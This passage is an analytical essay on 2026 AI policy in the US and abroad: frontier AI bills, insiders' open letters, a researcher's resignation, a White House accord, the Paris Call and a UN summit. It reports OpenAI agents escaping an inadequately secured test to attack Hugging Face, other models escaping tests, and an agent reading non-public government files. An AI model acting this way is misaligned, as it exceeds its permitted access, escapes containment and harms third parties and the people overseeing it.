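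Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced a second House bill, the FRONTIER Act. Its bill number is eight after the Kill Switch Act's, so they must have introduced it at almost the same time. It covers risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting, and as introduced it would stop states from adding new duties in those areas. It cannot be a reaction to Hugging Face, because it grew out of a draft the two had been circulating in June.

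Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, announced an investigation of OpenAI and gave Sam Altman until 1 October to answer 16 questions. On 15 September he and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, pressed for a vote on their bill to create a federal programme that would assess and monitor AI systems. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reports that they wrote that recent incidents had "removed lingering doubts" about the damage AI agents could do. They had introduced the bill in 2025, so in Kingdon's terms they already had a proposal and the incident supplied the problem.

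### Warnings from inside the companies

On 28 July, a week after OpenAI's announcement, 1,134 people who worked at companies building frontier models published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". The signatories came from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and several smaller firms, and included Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026). The number of signatories later passed 1,300.

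The signatories said that they "could be close to automating AI research", after which AI might improve faster than people could understand or control it (quoted in the Arms Control Association's *Nobel Laureates Call for Slowing AI, Nuclear Arms Races*). They wanted countries to jointly develop tools that could verify a slowdown and hold every company to the same rules at the same time, whereas the 2023 pause letter had asked for an immediate stop. Their proposal answers the objection that defeated the pause letter, that whoever slows down first loses.

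The organisers of the letter had probably started before the Hugging Face incident, because a week is a short time to draft a text and collect more than a thousand signatures from competing companies. The letter is also about automated research, which played no part in the intrusion. *More than 1200 AI experts call for framework to manage pace* does report that the incident had made the debate more urgent. The Rome Declaration, in which Nobel laureates and other experts called for slowing both AI and the nuclear arms race, was more clearly independent of the incident. They presented it on 16 July, the day Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion.

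Jacob Coxon's warning seems to have moved lawmakers most. Coxon, a researcher, resigned from Anthropic in the second week of September and said that the companies' race to develop self-improving models might end in human extinction. Several other current and former employees of Anthropic and OpenAI also spoke out. On 10 September the news site Semafor cited people with knowledge of talks between the senators Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, and Ted Cruz and John Thune, both Republicans. According to LaCasse, these sources said Coxon's resignation was the main reason for a safety bill that the three were preparing. They thought the bill was the only realistic chance of a law before the November elections.

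This is the most direct evidence from 2026 that a warning led to a legislative effort, but it is anonymous, and people promoting a bill may prefer a story about a conscience-stricken researcher to one about a long negotiation. In her own statement, Klobuchar mentioned only "commonsense guardrails". Still, a resignation might work better than a letter, because Coxon gave up his job while the 1,134 signatories kept theirs, and because a senator can invite one man to explain himself.

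On 12 September, Amodei published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that the companies coordinate how fast they advance, and that governments cooperate worldwide. He committed Anthropic to the first of these without waiting for others, and Altman promised that OpenAI would match it. Three days before the essay, OpenAI had also asked Congress for mandatory national safety rules. OpenAI had an obvious interest in looking responsible, since its agents had just attacked another firm.

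On 14 September Trump asked on his social network when the leaders of an industry had ever called for rules that could bankrupt them, and called the idea of AI destroying humanity a "HOAX". Mike Johnson, the Republican speaker, signalled that the House would not act before a six-week recess that ran past the elections. Even so, Solender credits the "doomsday warnings" with reviving the Kill Switch and FRONTIER bills, and Lieu promoted his bill again after Coxon resigned. Within two months reporters had linked the Kill Switch Act to both an incident and a resignation, and both links are plausible.

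### The White House accord

Two weeks after Trump called the danger a hoax, he signed an accord with the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The companies agreed on 29 September to measures such as having internal and external auditors assess safety. The accord is unenforceable but does not rule out later regulation, and Trump has encouraged the industry to police itself, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026).

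The accord came ten weeks after OpenAI's disclosure and 17 days after Amodei's essay. Its outside auditors resemble Amodei's embedded evaluators more than anything in the Kill Switch Act, so the essay may have influenced the accord's content. A simpler explanation is that most of the signatories wanted something like it by late September. Some had publicly asked for regulation, Congress was discussing penalties, and a voluntary accord was the mildest form of regulation they could get. On the five-step scale, the accord belongs with the promises seven companies made to Biden in 2023.

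### One incident, several interpretations

On 13 October about 400 scientists from 34 countries, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, published another open letter. They asked for an international body to set containment standards for AI systems that can carry out cyberattacks, and to keep a register of serious incidents that should eventually be public. They also wanted developers to isolate new models from outside networks at first, under independent oversight. They argued that voluntary commitments were not enough (Reuters, *Around 400 researchers call for international body to enforce safety standards*, 2026).

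These scientists asked for something more concrete than the signatories of 2023 had. They could do so because several models had escaped from badly secured tests by 2026, whereas in 2023 nobody would have known which standard to demand.

Yann LeCun did not sign the letter. He has argued that the incidents were mainly engineering failures and do not show an existential risk, which follows from his view that engineers can build in adequate limits. His position is closer to the letter's than it seems, since containment standards are an engineering remedy, and governments regulate aircraft and bridges because engineering fails. His argument does weaken the case for treating the intrusion as evidence of extinction risk. The agents broke out of an inadequate enclosure, which is far from showing that an AI system could be impossible to contain.

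Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, took a third view, telling Reuters on 9 October that the AI Act was sufficient to deal with rogue AI. That is debatable, because the Act's duties for general-purpose models apply mainly once a company puts a model on the European market, and OpenAI had not released the model its agents used. Her position is also convenient for the EU, which had spent the year simplifying the Act and postponing parts of it.

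Clément Delangue, a founder of Hugging Face, drew a lesson that none of these people had suggested, telling the UN Security Council in September, "We were attacked by AI, but more importantly, we defended ourselves with AI." His company had relied on a Chinese model for its defence because comparable American tools had more restrictions, according to The Business Times' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*. Although his company was the victim of the incident, he was in effect arguing against some safeguards. His remark about defence was close to what Yudkowsky and Soares had expected companies to say after a survivable disaster.

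A government therefore cannot work out what to do from an incident alone. After an oil spill, people agree that the oil should have stayed in the tanker, but after the Hugging Face intrusion they disagreed about whether the fault lay in the model, the test, the law or the restrictions on other models. Experts had to interpret the incident, and they did so in several ways. The letter's signatories probably had the strongest argument on containment, where the facts were clear, but the intrusion did little to settle the older dispute about extinction.

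### The Paris Call

Outside the United States, governments mostly responded through joint declarations. On 21 September the president of Finland and the prime minister of Norway launched the Call for Control of Frontier AI Models. They wanted companies to adopt mandatory pre-release testing and asked UN members to explore an international institution that could set standards and convene states when a model crossed a danger threshold. Leaders and senior officials from at least 18 other countries endorsed the call, as did Ursula von der Leyen, according to Asianet Newsable's *UN Chief Welcomes Call for Control of Frontier AI Models by Finland* (2026). Two days later France convened the Security Council meeting at which Delangue, Altman, Amodei and Bengio spoke. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, answered that "you cannot govern technology you do not understand".

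Emmanuel Macron then invited governments and companies to a meeting on 9 November, which about fifty people attended in person or by video. It ended with the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. Signatories promised a common framework for evaluating frontier models, a public repository of non-sensitive findings, and earlier warning of serious incidents. Governments promised confidential channels for whistleblowers. Developers promised to disclose known risks and to keep the ability to shut down their models.

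The signatories gave a general reason. They said frontier models cross borders, so the risks are global and no state or company can manage them alone. Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists five precedents, all official meetings or pledges: the G7's Hiroshima process, the company commitments made at Seoul in 2024, a G7 meeting on AI at Évian in June, the Security Council meeting, and the Finnish and Norwegian call. It does not mention Hugging Face, any open letter, the International AI Safety Report or the UN scientific panel.

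The incident's influence on the text is easier to see in the details. Developers promised shutdown mechanisms that also work "during training and internal use", and the signatories want to share information about "serious cyber and AI control incidents". Before July, a summit text would probably have concentrated on released products. OpenAI, whose agents caused the incident, and Hugging Face, which they attacked, both signed. Macron was a little more open in his own message that day. He wrote in French that AI was advancing very fast and that "we have already seen" that this brings real risks.

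Published counts of the signatories differ:

| Source | Governments | Companies |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026), dated 9 November | 6 | 10 |
| Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), 10 November | 9 | 9 |
| Macron's message to the Bridgetown summit, 23 November | 18 | 11 "AI leaders" |

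Most of the difference comes from timing, because the declaration stayed open to new signatories. Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom took part in the meeting but appear only on the Dutch list, so they presumably signed shortly afterwards. The Canadian text also lacks the word "verification" in a sentence where the French and Dutch texts include it, which suggests that Ottawa published an earlier version. The Dutch list omits the Japanese company Sakana AI without explanation. This may be a mistake, since Macron's later total is higher than either list. Some reports mention seven companies, but that was the number whose executives attended, according to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026).

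The missing signatures matter more than the total. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the United States did not sign, although Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent joined the meeting. China, Google and Meta did not sign either.

The Paris Call contains no deadlines or penalties, and Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) noted the same of the French communiqué. The declaration's firmest promises are qualified. For example, developers will support independent evaluation only "where appropriate" and in ways consistent with what they already do. The French Center for AI Safety, which helped organise the 2025 red lines campaign, complained that the text was too weak. The Paris signatories did not set shared limits on risk, let alone the enforceable bans that the campaign had demanded.

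### The Bridgetown summit

Two weeks later the United Nations and Barbados held a special summit on AI safety in Bridgetown. It closed on 23 November with a call for member states "to begin discussions" on a multilateral framework for managing AI risks. That is a minimal outcome, and it counts as attention on the five-step scale.

Its organisers gave both incidents and warnings as reasons. António Guterres said that recent outages and cyberattacks had exposed how vulnerable digital systems were, that AI was amplifying the threats, and that systems had behaved in ways their own developers did not always anticipate. He added, according to dpa-AFX, "We have a responsibility to take those warnings seriously." WAM (2026) reports that he cited AI developers' warnings about possible existential risks alongside the outages and attacks.

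Guterres had wanted a larger UN role in AI well before 2026, so the incidents and warnings gave him arguments for a policy he already favoured. He also grouped outages and cyberattacks with the risk of an AI system escaping control, but most of them are unrelated to that risk, and a government could deal with them by spending more on ordinary computer security.

Macron used the occasion to argue that companies should have to accept the Paris principles before selling in a market. That would supply the missing penalty if enough countries required it. Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, intends to put AI at the top of the G20's agenda when Britain chairs it in 2027. Neither plan had become policy by early December.

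### The midterm elections

Democrats won control of both houses of the US Congress on 3 November. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that they will have at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. In an NBC exit poll, more than half of voters said that AI and data centres had strongly influenced their choice of candidates.

Lau and colleagues read this as something like a mandate to deal with AI. The poll is weaker evidence than that because it asked about AI and data centres together, so voters who fear that a data centre will raise their electricity bills and voters who fear extinction would both have answered yes. People also tend to agree that an issue is important when a pollster names it. A September poll by AP and the research centre NORC found that 64% of Americans thought AI was developing too fast. That is closer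 to the subject of the warnings, but it also does not separate concerns about jobs, prices and safety. The president's party usually loses seats in midterms anyway.

The election changes who sets the agenda. House Democrats chose Lieu, the sponsor of the Kill Switch Act, for their fourth-highest post on 18 November, so he will help decide what reaches the floor in January. But 56 senators are four short of the 60 needed to pass most bills, and Trump can veto any that pass. The Democrats have also not agreed on how to organise the work. Hakeem Jeffries, who is due to become speaker, had not ruled out a special committee on AI, and some incoming committee leaders were lobbying against it to protect their own powers.

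### Where the bills stood in December

Congress had passed no law on frontier AI by early December 2026. Bills that do not pass before the new Congress meets on 3 January will lapse.

| Proposal | Main content | Position in early December 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI Kill Switch Act (Lieu, Moran) | Power for Homeland Security to order a slowdown or shutdown | In the House Homeland Security Committee; Lieu wants a vote before January |
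| FRONTIER Act (Obernolte, Trahan) | Disclosure, audits and incident reporting; limits on state rules | Trahan is rewriting it; Obernolte has not agreed to the changes |
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | Federal programme to assess and monitor AI systems | Not enacted; the sponsors asked for a vote in September |
| Klobuchar–Cruz–Thune bill | Guardrails for risky AI systems | Not enacted; Semafor's sources had expected it in mid-September |
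| American Leadership in AI Act (Obernolte, Lieu) | More than 20 earlier proposals in one package | Introduced in April; no committee has worked through the text |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (Obernolte) | Protection for staff who report dangers | In committee since May 2025 |
| Sanders proposal | Permanent ban on superintelligence | Not enacted |

Lieu was also drafting a bill on testing, auditing and disclosure, and three other House members had published an outline of their own. More than two dozen members had formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which plans to act as a rapid-response group when an AI system malfunctions and to advise Congress on the causes. The caucus is the clearest institutional effect of the summer's incidents in Congress, though it has no legal powers.

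The main obstacle for the FRONTIER Act is the long-running dispute over whether federal rules should override state laws. Trahan's version, which she summarised on 19 November, would set a federal minimum and let states keep stricter rules. Lieu also wants a minimum. Obernolte's original text would have overridden stricter state rules, and without him the bill would lose its Republican sponsor.

In December, the AI measure with the best prospects was a set of limits on chip exports to China. Leaders of both parties in the House supported adding it to the annual defence bill after an espionage scandal at the chipmaker Nvidia. The measure had little to do with warnings or rogue agents, but AP reported that hearings on the scandal had added to the sense of urgency about AI in general. Anyone who credits any 2027 safety law to Hugging Face or Coxon would therefore also need to consider the effect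 of the Nvidia scandal.

### Overlapping causes

| Date in 2026 | Response | Cause that participants or reporters credited |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 June | Executive Order 14409 | Anthropic's Mythos announcement, though one source says the plan was older |
| 23 July | AI Kill Switch Act | The Hugging Face incident; later revived by employees' warnings |
| July | FRONTIER Act | A draft from June; later revived by employees' warnings |
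| September | Klobuchar–Cruz–Thune bill | Coxon's resignation |
| 15 September | Hawley and Blumenthal's demand for a vote | Incidents involving AI agents |
| 29 September | White House accord | Unclear; it followed both incidents and warnings |
| 9 November | Paris Call | Earlier official meetings and the global nature of the risk |
| 23 November | Bridgetown call | Cyberattacks, outages and developers' warnings |

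The right-hand column records the reasons people gave, and politicians choose reasons that suit their audience, but timing gives some independent evidence. The Kill Switch Act came two days after the incident, which makes the incident the obvious trigger, even if Lieu had the idea earlier. The bill then made little visible progress for seven weeks, and interest returned when Coxon resigned and his colleagues spoke out. The warning seems to have revived attention to an incident that politicians had begun to forget. But Congress is normally away for most of August, so interest in almost any bill would have picked up in September, and an election was two months off.

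A proposal's content can reveal more about what prompted it than its date does. Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would expand the reporting of safety incidents, which fits the Hugging Face incident. Lau and colleagues, citing Politico, report that it would also require disclosure and audits when AI systems help to build new models with little human involvement. The Hugging Face incident did not involve that danger, but Coxon and the employees who signed "Pacing the Frontier" had warned about it. The provision is therefore good evidence that the warnings added something to the bill that an incident alone would not have.

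Warnings and incidents also depended on each other, so it is wrong to assign them separate shares of the credit. The October letter was about incidents, and employees were believed partly because the public had just seen an AI system do something its developer did not intend. Some incidents were also unknown to the public until somebody chose to reveal them. On the day of the Security Council meeting, Australian Prime Minister Anthony Albanese told reporters that an OpenAI agent had infiltrated a government website in June and read files that were not public. The infiltration came a month before the Hugging Face incident, but it had no effect on policy that summer because the public had not heard of it.

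Although the effects of the warnings and the incidents are hard to separate, together they had produced only unpassed bills and a voluntary accord at the federal level by December. The United States had already reached voluntary commitments in June through Executive Order 14409, and a widely reported intrusion, warnings from more than a thousand insiders and a public resignation did not move federal policy beyond them. International policy did not advance further either, since the Paris Call is a more detailed version of the promises made at Seoul. The binding rules of the period came from the states, and California's new law on outside assessment of AI models, which Gavin Newsom signed in September, started from a draft written in 2025.

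Five months is a short time for a legislature, though. Congress took 17 months to pass the Oil Pollution Act after the Exxon Valdez ran aground, even though dead birds along the coast kept that spill in the news. The Hugging Face incident had no casualties. If the Congress that meets in January passes a frontier AI law, the order of events will not show whether the warnings, the incidents or the election produced it. However, the law's provisions on self-improving AI and on incidents during testing will show which of these lawmakers took into account.
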